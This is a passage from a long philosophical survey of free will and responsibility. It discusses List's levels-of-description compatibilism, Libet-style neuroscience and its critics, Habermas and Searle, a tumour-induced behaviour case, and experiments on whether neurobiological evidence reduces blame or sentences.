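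The test is harder to apply to beliefs that someone has planted. Suppose a neurosurgeon rewires a man's brain so that he believes something false, and he reasons sensibly from it to a harmful act. We are inclined to excuse him, but Dennett pointed out that a brain haemorrhage or tainted meat might have the same effect. If one such belief were always enough to excuse someone, we could never be sure that anyone was responsible, because even the most careful reasoning might depend on such a belief. It is also not obvious that hardened criminals would stop being responsible if a benevolent surgeon made them believe that honesty is the best policy.

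Dennett suspected that stories about implanted beliefs are not fully coherent. He imagined a man, Tom, whom someone has rewired to believe that he has an older brother in Cleveland. When someone at a party asks for the brother's name, Tom is baffled and wonders why he said he had one. A belief is normally connected to memories and other beliefs, and one that lacked these connections would hardly be a belief at all. This test may deal with crude cases, but it doesn't answer Pereboom's challenge. The selfishness of Pereboom's Professor Plum fits everything else about him, and in the third and fourth cases nobody bypassed his reasoning, so he seems to pass the test.

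### Tea, coffee and a hundred brain states

Dennett sometimes said that a person can be free without being able to do otherwise. The philosopher Christian List builds on Dennett's stances but denies this. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, applies a general theory that he has developed since 2014, according to which free will has three conditions:

1. **Intentional agency:** the agent acts towards goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
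2. **Alternative possibilities:** there is more than one thing the agent could do.
3. **Causal control:** the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what the agent does.

Someone who plans a burglary normally meets the conditions, while a sleepwalker who knocks over a lamp does not. Dennett's example of freedom without alternatives was Martin Luther, who supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when the Church asked him to renounce his criticisms. On List's view, Luther could have renounced them, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

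List thinks we have evidence that people have alternative courses of action because we assume so when we explain what they do. To explain a vote, political scientists suppose that the voter could have voted for any of several parties, compared them and picked one. They would have to abandon this kind of explanation if they thought she had only one option. Dennett often treated the success of such explanations as all there is to being an agent, whereas List treats it only as evidence of agency.

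List argues that a voter can have several options even if earlier physical states determine what she will do, because what is possible depends on the level of description, meaning the finer or coarser vocabulary we use to describe a system's state. A coarser description can have features that a finer one lacks. The physicist Sean Carroll gives a comparison in *Philosophy, Physics, and How It All Fits Together*. The laws that govern individual molecules don't distinguish past from future, but the laws of heat do, because disorder in an isolated system increases over time.

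A toy model shows how this might work for choices. Suppose a woman in her kitchen wants a hot drink but has not yet decided which. Suppose also that 100 exact physical states of her and the kitchen, or micro-states, all count as this one psychological state, or macro-state. The physical laws are deterministic, so each micro-state has only one future. In 60 of them she makes tea, and in the other 40 she makes coffee. If she is in one of the 60, it is physically impossible for her to make coffee. But the macro-state does not determine which micro-state she is in, so both tea and coffee are possible given the macro-state.

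If we assume that all 100 micro-states are equally likely, her chance of making tea is 60 per cent given the macro-state, but either 0 or 100 per cent given any one micro-state. The proportions do not affect what is possible, since coffee would still be possible if only one micro-state led to it. List holds that the possibilities relevant to free will are those at the psychological level. He concludes that an agent's choices can be undetermined at that level even if physics is deterministic.

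If all 100 micro-states led to tea, however, tea would be her only possibility even at the psychological level. This makes predictable choices a problem. List dislikes alcohol, and his friends can predict that he will order something else in a restaurant, but he maintains that he could order wine. In the toy model, that would be true only if at least one micro-state compatible with his settled dislike led to his ordering wine. It seems odd that his freedom should depend on whether there is one. List might say that wine is an option because we need to mention it to explain why he rejected it. In that case, wine would be an option even if no micro-state led to it.

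List's standard excludes some of Dennett's intentional systems. We can describe a simple chess computer as considering its options and choosing the best, but a rule that assigns one move to each position explains its moves just as well, so List does not credit it with free will. He argues that we cannot in practice explain what people do without treating them as choosers. One objection is that this makes free will depend on the limits of our computers, since someone with unlimited computing power could predict a voter's behavior from her molecules. List could reply that such a person would still miss what the many different micro-states of a woman who wants tea have in common.

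### The cause that makes a difference

Alternatives are not enough for free will if something other than the woman's state of mind settles which one she takes. To explain causal control, List uses an account of causation that he and Peter Menzies published in 2009. On this account, a mental state is the difference-making cause of an action if two counterfactuals are true:

1. If the person had not had the mental state, she would not have performed the action.
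2. If she had had the mental state in other, similar circumstances, she would still have performed the action.

Suppose that a moment later the woman has decided on tea. She is in one of 60 micro-states that could underlie this intention, all of which lead to tea. Without the intention she would have made coffee or nothing, so the first counterfactual is true. She would also have made tea if the kitchen had been slightly colder, so the second is true as well. However, the first counterfactual fails for her exact micro-state. If one neuron had fired a millisecond later, she would have been in a different micro-state, but probably still one of the 60, and she would have made tea anyway. Her exact micro-state was enough to produce the tea, but it was too specific to be what made the difference.

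This is a good answer to Malcolm, who reasoned that since the man's neural state was sufficient, his desire for his hat was idle. It also helps with the complaint that Davidson gave reasons too small a causal role. A neuroscientist could still group the 60 micro-states together and say that being in one of them made the difference, so the answer does not show that only mental states make a difference. But List needs to claim only that the intention makes a difference, and he accepts that something physical underlies it.

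However, difference-making is a modest kind of control. When neuroscientists press a button that makes Professor Plum reason selfishly, he forms an intention to kill, and that intention may pass both tests. He would not have killed anyone without it. So we can use List's third condition to show that Plum's intention controlled his act, but not to settle whether he had any control over forming it.

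### Could Afia have stayed in her chair?

If we know only that a pack of cards has been shuffled, any of the 52 cards may be on top. But if the top card is the seven of clubs, nobody can turn it over and find the queen of hearts. The other 51 cards are possibilities only because the description "a shuffled pack" leaves out which card is on top. Perhaps coffee is likewise a possibility for the woman only because the description "wants a hot drink" leaves out some of the facts.

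Menges (2021), in *Free will, determinism, and the right levels of description*, makes this objection with a scientist called Afia, who is sitting down and wants some water. Two micro-states could underlie her desire, one leading her to get up and the other to stay seated. She gets up, so we can infer which micro-state she was in. It then seems natural to say that there was nothing she could have done to stay in her chair. Menges grants that staying was compatible with her desire, but concludes that in one ordinary sense she could not have done otherwise, because physical determinism left only one course open to her.

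An example in List's 2019 book *Why Free Will Is Real*, adapted from the linguist Angelika Kratzer, offers a possible reply. A judge asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise. A philosopher in court says no, given the entire microphysical history of the world up to the crime. The philosopher has misunderstood the judge, who was asking about the murderer's options as a psychologist would describe them. Anyone who says that Afia could not have stayed in her chair may be making the same mistake. List can also distinguish Afia from the pack of cards. We explain what she did by supposing that she had options, but we can explain why the top card is the seven of clubs without supposing that it is undecided.

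Menges answers that the philosopher seems mistaken only because judges ask legal questions. Suppose Afia once thought of studying law but went on to win the Nobel Prize for physics, and someone asks whether she could have become a lawyer. The person asking may want to know whether she had the talent, whether a legal career was compatible with her state of mind at the time, or whether any path led from her actual condition to a legal career. List's theory answers the question about her state of mind. The question about paths is just as natural, and if determinism is true, the answer is no.

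Since the ordinary meaning of "could" does not settle the matter, Menges asks which meaning is relevant to blame. In one example, Charlie, another physicist, murders Afia so that she won't win the Nobel Prize before him. The desire that led him to kill her could have rested on a different micro-state, in which case he would have spared her. In a very similar world, Dadi murders Afia with the same motive, doubts and reasoning. The only difference is that each of Dadi's mental states could have rested on just one micro-state. In List's sense, Charlie could have done otherwise and Dadi could not. If responsibility requires free will in this sense, Dadi is not to blame, although Charlie may be.

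The micro-state from which Charlie would have spared Afia never occurred, and it is very hard to believe that its mere possibility could make him guiltier than Dadi. Menges also notes the strange consequence that, on List's view, we could discover that physics is deterministic and keep our free will, but would lose it if we discovered that each mental state can have only one physical basis.

List might insist that Dadi had no choice and that this matters morally, but Menges says that List would have to explain why. List separates free will from responsibility because he takes free will to be a matter of description and explanation, and responsibility to be a moral one. He thinks that great apes probably have free will but are not morally responsible, because they largely lack the capacity to think about right and wrong. But this allows only for agents who are free without being responsible,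 and Dadi seems to be responsible without being free in List's sense.

Menges recommends starting with two moral questions: what kind of blame we are asking about, and what control someone must have for that blame to be fair. Only then, on his approach, should we ask psychologists whether people have that control. A person may need more control for punishment to be fair than for resentment to be fair.

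Dennett and List hold a qualified version of the two-questions view, because they think there is someone to hold responsible only if we can explain a system's behaviour by its beliefs and aims. Kelsen thought a norm was enough to make people free. List separates responsibility from physical explanation, but not from explanation in general. If psychologists found that they could explain everything people do better without mentioning wants or choices, he would lose his evidence that people are agents.

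### Persons without selves

The philosopher Mark Siderits found a similar separation of levels in Buddhist philosophy and has defended it in essays since 1987. Many Buddhist philosophers distinguish two kinds of truth. A statement is conventionally true if it fits common sense and reliably helps people get what they want. It is ultimately true only if it describes how things are without relying on objects we have put together in thought. An ancient dialogue between the monk Nāgasena and King Milinda illustrates the distinction with a chariot. "Chariot" is a convenient word for wheels, an axle and a frame arranged in a certain way. "Person" is similarly a convenient word for a series of physical and mental events, each of which causes later ones, and no self exists in addition to the series.

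Siderits uses the Buddhist distinction between ultimate and conventional truth to defend a kind of compatibilism. Ultimately there are only impersonal events, and earlier ones may determine later ones. Persons, choices and responsibility belong to conventional truth. He argues that we must not mix the two vocabularies, so we cannot state a conflict between them. If he is right, a thief can be responsible although he has no self, and a choice needs no inner decider, just as a chariot needs no spirit to make a journey. In Nāgasena's example, a man who has stolen some mangoes protests that they are not the ones the owner planted. The king agrees that he still deserves punishment, because the stolen mangoes grew from the planted ones. Similarly, a man in prison can deserve punishment for what an earlier part of the same series of events did.

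Like Dennett and List, Siderits makes agency partly a matter of explanation, since events belong to one person only if they have the right causal connections. But he separates the vocabularies more strictly than they do, and this separation probably does not protect responsibility. An incompatibilist can state the Consequence Argument entirely in conventional terms, since it is about what the thief could control, not about impersonal events.

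Buddhists have also used facts about causes to criticise blame. Śāntideva, an eighth-century Indian monk, observed that we do not get angry with bile when it makes us ill, and asked why we get angry with people, who are equally driven by causes. Siderits could say that this is only advice for reducing anger, useful whatever people deserve. But Śāntideva seems to be giving a reason why the anger is mistaken, and if it is a good reason, facts about causes do bear on whether to blame the thief.

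## The challenge from neuroscience since 1983 and Habermas's reply

Śāntideva could not observe the causes he thought drove people to do wrong. In 1983 the American physiologist Benjamin Libet and three colleagues published an experiment that seemed to record such causes in the half-second before someone moves a finger.

### A spot on a clock face

Libet's participants watched a spot of light travel round a clock face once every 2.56 seconds. They flexed a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it, without planning the moment in advance, and afterwards reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the forearm showed when the muscle became active, and electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in the brain's electrical activity that precedes voluntary movements. Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke had discovered this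 change in the 1960s. It is too small to see in a single recording, so Libet averaged about 40 at a time.

When participants had not planned their movements, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active, but they reported wanting to move only about 200 milliseconds before. To check how accurate these reports were, Libet also asked them when they felt a weak stimulus to the skin, and their answers were about 50 milliseconds too early. Correcting for this would put the wish to move even later. So the brain activity seemed to begin at least a third of a second before anyone was aware of wanting to move.

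Libet concluded that the brain begins voluntary acts unconsciously. He did not conclude from this that people lack free will. Some participants reported suppressing urges, and he thought that a person who becomes aware of an urge still has time to veto it. But a veto presumably begins unconsciously too, and it is hard to see why it would be free if the urge was not.

In 2008 Chun Siong Soon and colleagues in Leipzig and Berlin extended the interval from milliseconds to seconds. Their participants chose between a left and a right button while lying in a brain scanner, and patterns of brain activity several seconds beforehand predicted the choice with about 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

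### Guilt without freedom

The German neuroscientists Wolf Singer and Gerhard Roth thought findings like these should change the criminal law. In 2004 Singer published an essay whose title means "Wiring determines us: we should stop talking about freedom". Both argued that an offender could only have done what his brain produced, so courts should not treat him as guilty in the sense of deserving to suffer. They still wanted the state to protect the public and to use sanctions to change people's behavior.

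Roth applied the same reasoning to admirable people. He claimed that people with very strong wills are not free, because the prospect of reward drives them towards goals such as a Nobel Prize or the life of a monk (quoted by Müller, 2013, in *Determinism*). Müller worries about what would replace guilt. If courts turned from punishing crimes to preventing them, and tried to identify future criminals from their brains, someone would have to decide how much evidence justified acting against a person who had not yet committed a crime.

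Roth's argument depends mainly on the claim that the brain obeys natural laws, and little on Libet's experiment. It applies even to a wish for a Nobel Prize, which someone can be aware of for decades, not just for the fifth of a second before she acts on it. Bok, in *The Implications of Advances in Neuroscience for Freedom of the Will*, accordingly treats the worry about neuroscience as an instance of the older worry about determinism. If she is right, neuroscientists have made the worry more vivid without adding a new argument, and a flaw in the experiment would not remove it.

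### What the readiness potential measures

Libet's conclusion follows only if the start of the readiness potential is the start of a decision to move. In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed another explanation. Brain activity constantly drifts up and down, and when people have no reason to move at a particular moment, they may move when this drift crosses a threshold. If a researcher lines up and averages only the stretches of recording that end in a movement, the average will rise slowly towards the threshold, even though nothing was decided when the rise began. Similarly, averaging the height of the sea just before each wave that spilled over a harbour wall would show a steady rise, but the earlier part of that rise would not have made the spill inevitable.

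On this account, the decision may come when the activity crosses the threshold, much closer to the time at which Libet's participants reported wanting to move. Schurger and his colleagues tested the idea by asking people to move at once whenever they heard an occasional click. Those who responded fastest had already been showing activity like the readiness potential before the click, although they could not have predicted it.

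Another experiment suggests that the readiness potential does not commit anyone to moving. In 2016 Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues used a computer to detect readiness potentials as they occurred and show a stop signal. People could usually cancel the movement unless the stop signal came less than about 200 milliseconds before it. In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues asked people to choose between charities. The readiness potential appeared when both charities would receive the same amount whatever the participant chose, but it was largely absent when the choice affected which charity would receive a large donation. If this result holds up, we can learn little from Libet's readiness potential about the choices for which people are usually blamed.

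*Slow ramping emerges from spontaneous fluctuations in spiking neural networks*, which Jake Gavenas and colleagues published in 2024, explains how the drift might arise. They built a computer model of connected neurons in which random fluctuations produced slow rises in activity about two seconds before it crossed a threshold. The model predicted that neurons whose activity rises together would already have been firing in related ways before the rise, and they found this pattern in recordings from single neurons in human patients.

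None of this shows that people have free will. A random drift in someone's brain is no more her choice than an unconscious decision would be. The later work undermines the claim that a person's brain has determined what she will do before she knows about it, but not the more general claim that her choices have physical causes. Müller raises a different objection, taken from Habermas, that studying movements removed from every situation cannot show how people act freely in complicated situations. Libet's participants had no reason to flex a wrist now instead of a second later. They had reasons for joining the experiment and following the instructions, but they had made those decisions before the spot began to move.

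### Habermas on scientists who argue

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas replied to the neuroscientists in several essays, most fully in *The Language Game of Responsible Agency and the Problem of Free Will* (2007). He began with the practice of holding people to account, as in criminal trials. When a court asks a defendant why he did something, it assumes that better reasons could have moved him. Habermas thought that everyone who asks for or gives reasons makes this assumption by taking part in the exchange, without first accepting a theory of the will.

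Habermas argued, in a passage Italia quotes in *Deleting Individualities*, that researchers who described their discussion as a "dialogue of brains" could no longer understand what it means to correct a hypothesis in the light of better reasons. Suppose two neuroscientists disagree about whether a dip in a recording is a brain signal or the result of a loose electrode. If each regarded the other's remarks only as effects of brain activity, they might be able to predict who would give way, but they could not ask who ought to. Habermas held that knowledge is a normative concept. Learning something means getting it right, which is more than undergoing a change in one's neurons.

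Habermas distinguished the perspective of an observer, who explains events by their causes, from that of a participant, who understands and assesses reasons. This second perspective resembles Strawson's participant attitude, but Habermas emphasised argument rather than resentment, which was Strawson's emphasis. He claimed that we cannot translate a description from one perspective into the other without changing its meaning. He also claimed that we need both, because observers have to justify their findings to one another and participants live in a world of physical objects.

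Habermas combined epistemic dualism, the view that we know things from two perspectives, with ontological monism, the view that only one natural world exists. He suggested that human beings acquired the two perspectives by learning as they evolved in this world. As Müller explains, Habermas also tried to show how reasons can affect brains without anything ghostly acting on them. Reasons exist in speech, writing and other signs that people can hear or see, and children's brains develop in response to these signs as they grow up in a culture. On this account, the "I" who decides is a product of social life, not an inner decider.

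Habermas responded to the idea that physics describes the one world completely and leaves out freedom by arguing that nobody can describe the universe from outside every human practice. According to *Inconsistency of ultimate description of "the universe'* (2007), a blog post about the essay, he quoted the philosopher Martin Seel, who held that our sense of freedom looks like a fiction only from such an imaginary position. In a footnote quoted by the same blog in *Is Habermas a compatibilist?* (2007), Habermas called himself a compatibilist "of sorts" but rejected the usual compatibilist assumption that sciences modelled on physics describe nature adequately.

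Habermas seems right that scientists must make some assumptions about one another in order to argue, but they may need to assume less than he thought. The researcher who points out the loose electrode has to suppose that her colleague can recognise a good reason and change his mind because of it, but not that earlier causes leave open whether he will. Dennett's calculator example shows that a process can be determined and still give the correct answer. An incompatibilist who denies that anyone deserves punishment can therefore consistently go on arguing with his colleagues.

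### Searle's objections

Habermas's essay was the lead article in a special issue of *Philosophical Explorations*. *Free Will as Part of Nature* (Anderson 2007) lists commentaries on it by Timothy Schroeder, Randolph Clarke, John Searle and Michael Quante.

The American philosopher Searle (2007), in *Neuroscience, Intentionality and Free Will*, objected first that Habermas had separated the two vocabularies too sharply. Habermas had claimed that states of the body, unlike reasons, cannot contradict each other. Searle replied that he wanted another glass of wine but also wanted to be sober for the drive home. Both desires were processes in his brain, so two brain processes were inconsistent. Similarly, we can describe a remark as a sound or as a statement, and two sounds can contradict each other if they are statements. For Searle, neuroscience and talk of reasons describe one system at two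 levels, and neuroscientists had already begun to study consciousness and decision-making instead of treating the brain like a car engine.

Searle is right that one event can have both descriptions, as Davidson had argued. But to find the inconsistency we have to know what each of the two desires is for, and we could not learn this by measuring the firing of neurons unless we could already interpret some of that firing as desires. Habermas can keep the claim that the descriptions differ in meaning while giving up the claim that reasons never belong to a causal account. Davidson's case of the nurse who may have acted from mercy or from greed is a good reason to give up the second claim.

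Searle's second objection concerned Habermas's claim that scientists commit a performative self-contradiction if they rely on free will in their research and then announce that no one has it. Searle replied that people often rely on an assumption during an investigation and end up refuting it. Someone studying colour vision may rely on the colours of her test cards and still conclude that colours are an illusion. He added that a real performative contradiction would be something like ordering someone not to obey that order.

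The analogy works for free will in Searle's sense, which requires that earlier causes do not determine what we choose, but less well for the ability to respond to reasons. A researcher who concluded that nobody believes anything because of the evidence would have to say the same of her own conclusion, and would have given us no reason to accept it. Habermas's argument is therefore a better defence of reasoning than of free will.

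Searle's third objection was that the dualism of perspectives has no bearing on the problem. A skier may think about her technique one moment and the physics of snow the next, but the snow is the same whichever she thinks about. Likewise, if the brain is deterministic, it remains deterministic when a person takes part in a discussion. Searle suspected Habermas of supposing that changing one's point of view changes the reality being viewed.

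This objection is serious if the question is whether determinism is true, but weaker if the question is whether a person must answer for what she did, since that depends partly on norms, which no study of snow or brains could supply. Searle regarded responsibility as a side issue. He thought that if determinism were true, everyone who had ever chosen chocolate over vanilla ice cream would have done so under a false presupposition, even in a society that had stopped blaming people. In his example, a determinist in a restaurant cannot tell the waiter that he will wait and see what he orders, because he would take even his refusal to choose to be a free act. But the example shows only that the diner has to make up his mind. His deliberation may be one of the causes of his order, and he can deliberate without believing that nothing determines the result.

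Finally, Searle accused Habermas of errors about causation and physics. Habermas had worried about how the mind can act "downwards" on the brain without violating the conservation of energy. Searle answered that he could make his motor neurons release the chemical acetylcholine whenever he liked by deciding to raise his arm. The decision adds no energy from outside, just as a spark plug adds no force beyond those of its molecules. He also objected that Habermas seemed to assume that physics is deterministic. Quantum mechanics, as Searle understood it, allows the same causes to have different effects. He thought it was up to scientists to find out whether this matters in the brain. He expected them to find that the brain is deterministic, in which case he would regard free will as an illusion.

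The answer about spark plugs is good, and very close to List's. The point about quantum mechanics helps less, partly because some physicists interpret the theory deterministically. In *The compatibilist fallacy*, the legal theorist Hage (2017) describes someone whose neurons fire without any cause and give him an urge to buy an ice cream. This person would seem to be the victim of the urge and not its author, so indeterminism in the brain would not by itself show that anyone is free.

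Quante (2007), in *Habermas on compatibilism and ontological monism*, criticised Habermas from the opposite direction, defending Harry Frankfurt's compatibilism. Habermas had accused compatibilists of moving unnoticed from one perspective to the other, as if being moved by a reason were the same as being determined by an observable cause. Quante argued that compatibilists need not believe that natural science describes everything, or that people think of their own acts in compatibilist terms while acting. A woman deciding whether to keep a promise thinks about the promise, not about determinism, and a philosopher can still say afterwards that her decision was both determined and free. Quante also asked whether an observer could fully describe nature in Habermas's broad sense, which includes minds. If so, a second perspective may be unnecessary. If not, Habermas must explain what makes it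 one nature.

The issue closes with Habermas's reply to all four commentators, but his essay already commits him to part of an answer to Searle. Since he accepts that there is only one world, he does not need to claim that taking the participant's perspective changes what happens in a brain. He can say that we apply the word "responsible" within that perspective, on grounds that participants can assess. He could then defend a form of the weak claim, that the two questions differ in meaning and purpose. But this would not answer a participant who argues, with reasons, that the practice treats offenders unfairly.

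### The schoolteacher's tumour

In 2003 the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a 40-year-old American schoolteacher who had begun to collect child pornography and had made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. He had no earlier history of attraction to children. A court convicted him and let him enter a treatment programme instead of going to prison, but the programme expelled him for propositioning staff and other patients. The night before his sentencing he went to hospital with a headache and said he was afraid he would rape his landlady. A scan showed a large tumour pressing on the right orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps control impulses and social behaviour. After surgeons removed the tumour, the urges disappeared, and some months later he returned home. When he began to have headaches and collect pornography again, a scan showed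 that the tumour had grown back, and surgeons removed it a second time.

Most people who hear this story blame the schoolteacher less once they learn about the tumour. This could be because the tumour caused his behaviour, or because it took away an ability that a person must have to be fairly blamed. Two other cases help to separate these explanations. Suppose a tumour gives a man such bad headaches that he loses his job, runs short of money and coolly decides to rob a shop. He would not have robbed it without the tumour, but he has no better excuse than a robber who lost his job when a factory closed. Now suppose a head injury leaves another man with exactly as little self-control as the schoolteacher had. He seems to have the same excuse, although he has no tumour. So the schoolteacher is excused because he lost the ability to control himself, and the tumour matters because it helps to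 show that he lost it.

The evidence that the tumour caused the schoolteacher's behaviour is fairly good. The behaviour was new, the threat of prison did not stop it, and it disappeared after surgery. But we cannot infer from one patient how such tumours usually affect people, or from the timing how much control he had lost. A new desire is not an excuse in itself, since some people are attracted to children and never harm one. The schoolteacher told his doctors that he had known his behaviour was wrong. He had also tried to conceal it, which suggests that he could still respond to some reasons, such as the risk of discovery. These facts support a partial excuse better than a complete one. When the urges returned, he had reason to suspect the cause, so he might be to blame for hiding them from his doctors even if he could no longer get rid of them by himself.

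Some people may instead excuse him because the desires did not seem to belong to him. He had a different character before the tumour and regained it afterwards, whereas a man who has always had such desires has no earlier self to compare. This affects our sympathy and the treatment, because surgeons cannot restore the second man to what he was. But if both men were equally unable to stop themselves, it seems unfair to blame the second more because his misfortune began earlier.

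### The film of a choice

The psychologists Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen doubted that people could keep causes and capacities separate. In *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything* (2004), they accepted that the law requires only that offenders be generally rational, so neuroscience need not change the law's official rules. But they thought that most people support retribution because they tacitly believe in a mind that stands outside the chain of causes. They imagined you watching a film of your brain activity as you chose between soup and salad, with software colouring the neurons that favour each. If scientists could show criminal decisions in such detail, they argued, people would see only neurons producing the choice. Greene and Cohen predicted "a rejection of free will as it is ordinarily conceived" (quoted in *Is Free Will an Illusion?*) and expected courts to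 punish for deterrence and public safety rather than retribution.

Greene and Cohen also described Mr Puppet, a rational criminal whom scientists designed by selecting his genes and controlling his upbringing. The case closely resembles Pereboom's Professor Plum cases, and compatibilists can answer it in the same ways.

The American law professor Stephen Morse had defended a legal version of the middle claim since the 1990s, arguing that causation is not an excuse. He called the contrary belief the "fundamental psycholegal error" because it would require the law to excuse everyone. In a passage from 2000 that Hage quotes, Morse wrote that the law treats a person as a creature who acts for reasons and can be guided by rules. Responsibility requires a general capacity for rationality, but the person need not use it on a particular occasion. A scan could therefore help a court decide whether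 the schoolteacher had this capacity, but only if it gave evidence about what he could understand and control.

Morse's reply is correct about the law's present excuses, and the variations on the schoolteacher's case support it. It does not refute Greene and Cohen's prediction, because people may stop wanting retribution whether or not the law gives them a reason to. Psychologists have tested whether brain-based explanations change the sentences people recommend. But even if people stopped wanting retribution after watching the film, we could still ask whether they had learnt something or had merely been distracted by the pictures. The film would seem to remove the chooser only to viewers who expected to see an inner decider, since others could say that they had watched someone choose soup.

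Morse's reply does not defeat a sceptic such as Pereboom either, who is willing to say that nobody deserves to suffer. The law's practice of punishing rational people does not show that they deserve punishment.

### Drawing cards before a wedding

Hage uses the term "compatibilist fallacy" for the attempt to defend responsibility by appealing to the practice of holding people responsible. Like Habermas, he distinguishes a view of people that begins with facts the sciences establish from one that begins with how people experience themselves as deciding and acting. In his account, compatibilists keep the two views apart by treating freedom and responsibility as statuses that a society assigns. Like Kelsen's account of freedom, this makes responsibility compatible with determinism, but only trivially. For example, a society could hold its dog breeders collectively responsible for whatever any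 dog did.

Hage's main example is Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher who asked in 2011 what kind of control responsibility requires. It might require that outside forces do not determine a person's decisions, or only that she can form true beliefs and match her decisions to her own desires and convictions. Dworkin chose the second because he thought it best interprets how we already hold people responsible. Hage objects that this infers what we ought to do from what we do.

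He compares Dworkin's method with an imaginary custom for predicting whether a marriage will be happy. The groom draws up to five cards, and the marriage is supposed to be happy if at least three are red or the first is the ace of spades. One day a groom draws the ace of hearts and then the ace of spades. Some people say he must continue, while others think such a splendid pair settles the matter. They could argue for years about the best interpretation of the rules, but it would be more sensible to ask why anyone draws cards to predict happiness.

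The comparison is a little unfair. Dworkin wanted the interpretation that shows a practice to be most worthwhile, not just the one that fits it best. The card custom also involves predictions, which we could test by asking couples whether they are happy, whereas blaming someone is not a prediction. But Hage needs only the claim that a well-established practice may be indefensible even on its best interpretation, which is clearly true. This counts against Strawson's view that our readiness to resent people needs no outside justification. Habermas is in a better position on reasoning, because nobody can argue against giving reasons without giving some. But people can ask an offender for his reasons without also making him suffer, so the fact that giving reasons is unavoidable does not justify the rest of the practice.

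Hage also argues that the appeal to capacities is circular. If Katarzyna hands in an exam without signing it, whether she could have signed depends on which facts we hold fixed. If we hold fixed only the laws of physics, she could have, and so could someone who had never learnt to write. If we hold fixed every fact about her and her past, she could not. Judges must choose something in between. They might hold fixed illiteracy, or a kidnapper's threat to her baby, but not a strong wish to break the rules. Hage thinks this choice is already a judgement about responsibility. If so, judges cannot then justify holding Katarzyna responsible by saying that she had the capacity to sign.

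This proves less than he claims. When an engineer says that a parked car can reach 100 miles an hour, she holds its engine fixed and varies the position of the accelerator. Her statement depends on that choice, but she can still be wrong about the car. Similarly, we can find out whether Katarzyna signs forms when she has an ordinary reason to, and the answer does not depend on whether we want to blame her. But we cannot find out in this way why that capacity, and not the stronger ability to do otherwise given her entire past, should be enough for blame. A court could have used such tests to discover how far the schoolteacher could restrain himself, but not to decide whether a man who could restrain himself, and didn't, deserves to suffer for it.

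## Experiments since 2005 on whether causal explanations change blame

In 2004 Greene and Cohen predicted that people would stop wanting retribution once neuroscientists could show them how brains produce crimes. Researchers can test this prediction by giving people explanations of bad behaviour and asking how much blame the wrongdoer deserves. The answers also show how far people treat the two questions as separate in practice. Someone who consistently followed the middle claim would blame the wrongdoer less only if the cause of his act showed something further, such as that he could not control himself.

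### Chemical imbalances and abusive parents

Monterosso, Royzman and Schwartz (2005), in *Explaining Away Responsibility*, gave college students and suburban residents questionnaires about people who had behaved badly. Each story explained the behaviour by either a physiological cause, such as a chemical imbalance, or an experiential one, such as abusive parents. The stories also varied in how commonly people with that background behaved the same way and how far the threat of punishment could deter them.

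If nearly everyone with a certain background attacks people, and no threat stops them, the urge is probably very hard to resist, whether it comes from a physiological imbalance or a cruel childhood. But participants' judgements depended less on how common the behaviour was among people with the same background, or on whether threats deterred it, than on the type of explanation. Participants excused people more readily when the explanation was physiological, and deterrence made a significant difference only in those cases. They were also more likely to describe physiologically explained behaviour as "automatic", and less likely to cite willpower or character.

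Monterosso and colleagues suggested that physiological explanations may reduce blame by making people think of causes that involve no purpose. If so, the participants assumed, somewhat as Malcolm did about the man on the ladder, that a physical explanation of an act leaves no room for the agent's reasons. That reasoning is hard to defend, since cruel parents can affect what their son does as an adult only by affecting his brain. The stories also gave participants more direct evidence about self-control, which they used less. This weakens the reply that a chemical imbalance is a better sign of lost self-control than an unhappy childhood is.

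Schwartz and Monterosso note in *Gray Matter's Gray Area* that the US Supreme Court explicitly considered the immaturity of brain regions involved in controlling behaviour when it ruled in 2005 that states could not execute people for crimes they committed as juveniles. But teenagers' impulsiveness, rather than the immaturity of their brains, seems relevant to blame, and parents knew about that impulsiveness long before brain scans existed.

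In *The double-edged sword*, Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery (2012) asked 181 US state trial judges to sentence a fictional robber, based on a real one in Georgia, who had savagely beaten a shop clerk with a gun. Every judge read expert evidence that the man was a psychopath and could not be treated. Half of them also read about the genetic and neurobiological causes of psychopathy. In each half, the defence presented the evidence to some judges to argue for a lighter sentence, and the prosecution presented it to the others to argue for a heavier one.

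Judges who read about the biological causes gave the man 12.83 years on average, and those who did not gave him 13.93. The biological evidence also raised the proportion of judges who listed a mitigating factor from 29.7 to 47.8 per cent. Medical Xpress' *Psychopaths get a break from biology* (2012) reports that judges usually give about nine years for this crime, so both groups' average sentences were longer than usual.

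Yet the judges who had read about biology did not rate the man as having less free will or less legal or moral responsibility. At face value, their ratings fit the middle claim, but the sentences they gave do not. The Psychologist suggests that their written reasons conflict with their ratings. It is also possible that they shortened his sentence out of pity, without thinking that he deserved less.

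Of the eleven states with enough judges to analyse separately, only Utah and Maryland showed a statistically significant reduction in the average sentence. In Colorado, New York and Tennessee the average rose, though not significantly. Remmel, Glenn and Cox (2018), in *Biological evidence regarding psychopathy does not affect mock jury sentencing*, found no effect among about 800 members of the public. *The effect of neuroscientific evidence on sentencing depends on how one conceives of reasons for incarceration* reports that German judges did not give shorter sentences, but more of them ordered the defendant into hospital against his will, which in Germany can last much longer than a prison sentence.

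Allen and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling the opposing effects of neurobiological evidence on criminal sentencing judgments*, offer a plausible explanation of these mixed results. A biological disorder makes an offender seem less responsible, but if people think it can't be treated, it also makes him seem more dangerous. The two effects may cancel each other out, which makes the length of a sentence a poor measure of blame. The effect of the evidence also depends on the defendant. The review *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* lists an experiment with 825 participants in which brain scans made death sentences rarer for defendants with schizophrenia but not for psychopaths. The evidence so far therefore mostly counts against Greene and Cohen's prediction, although nobody has been able to test it by showing jurors the film they imagined.

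### French fries in Universe A

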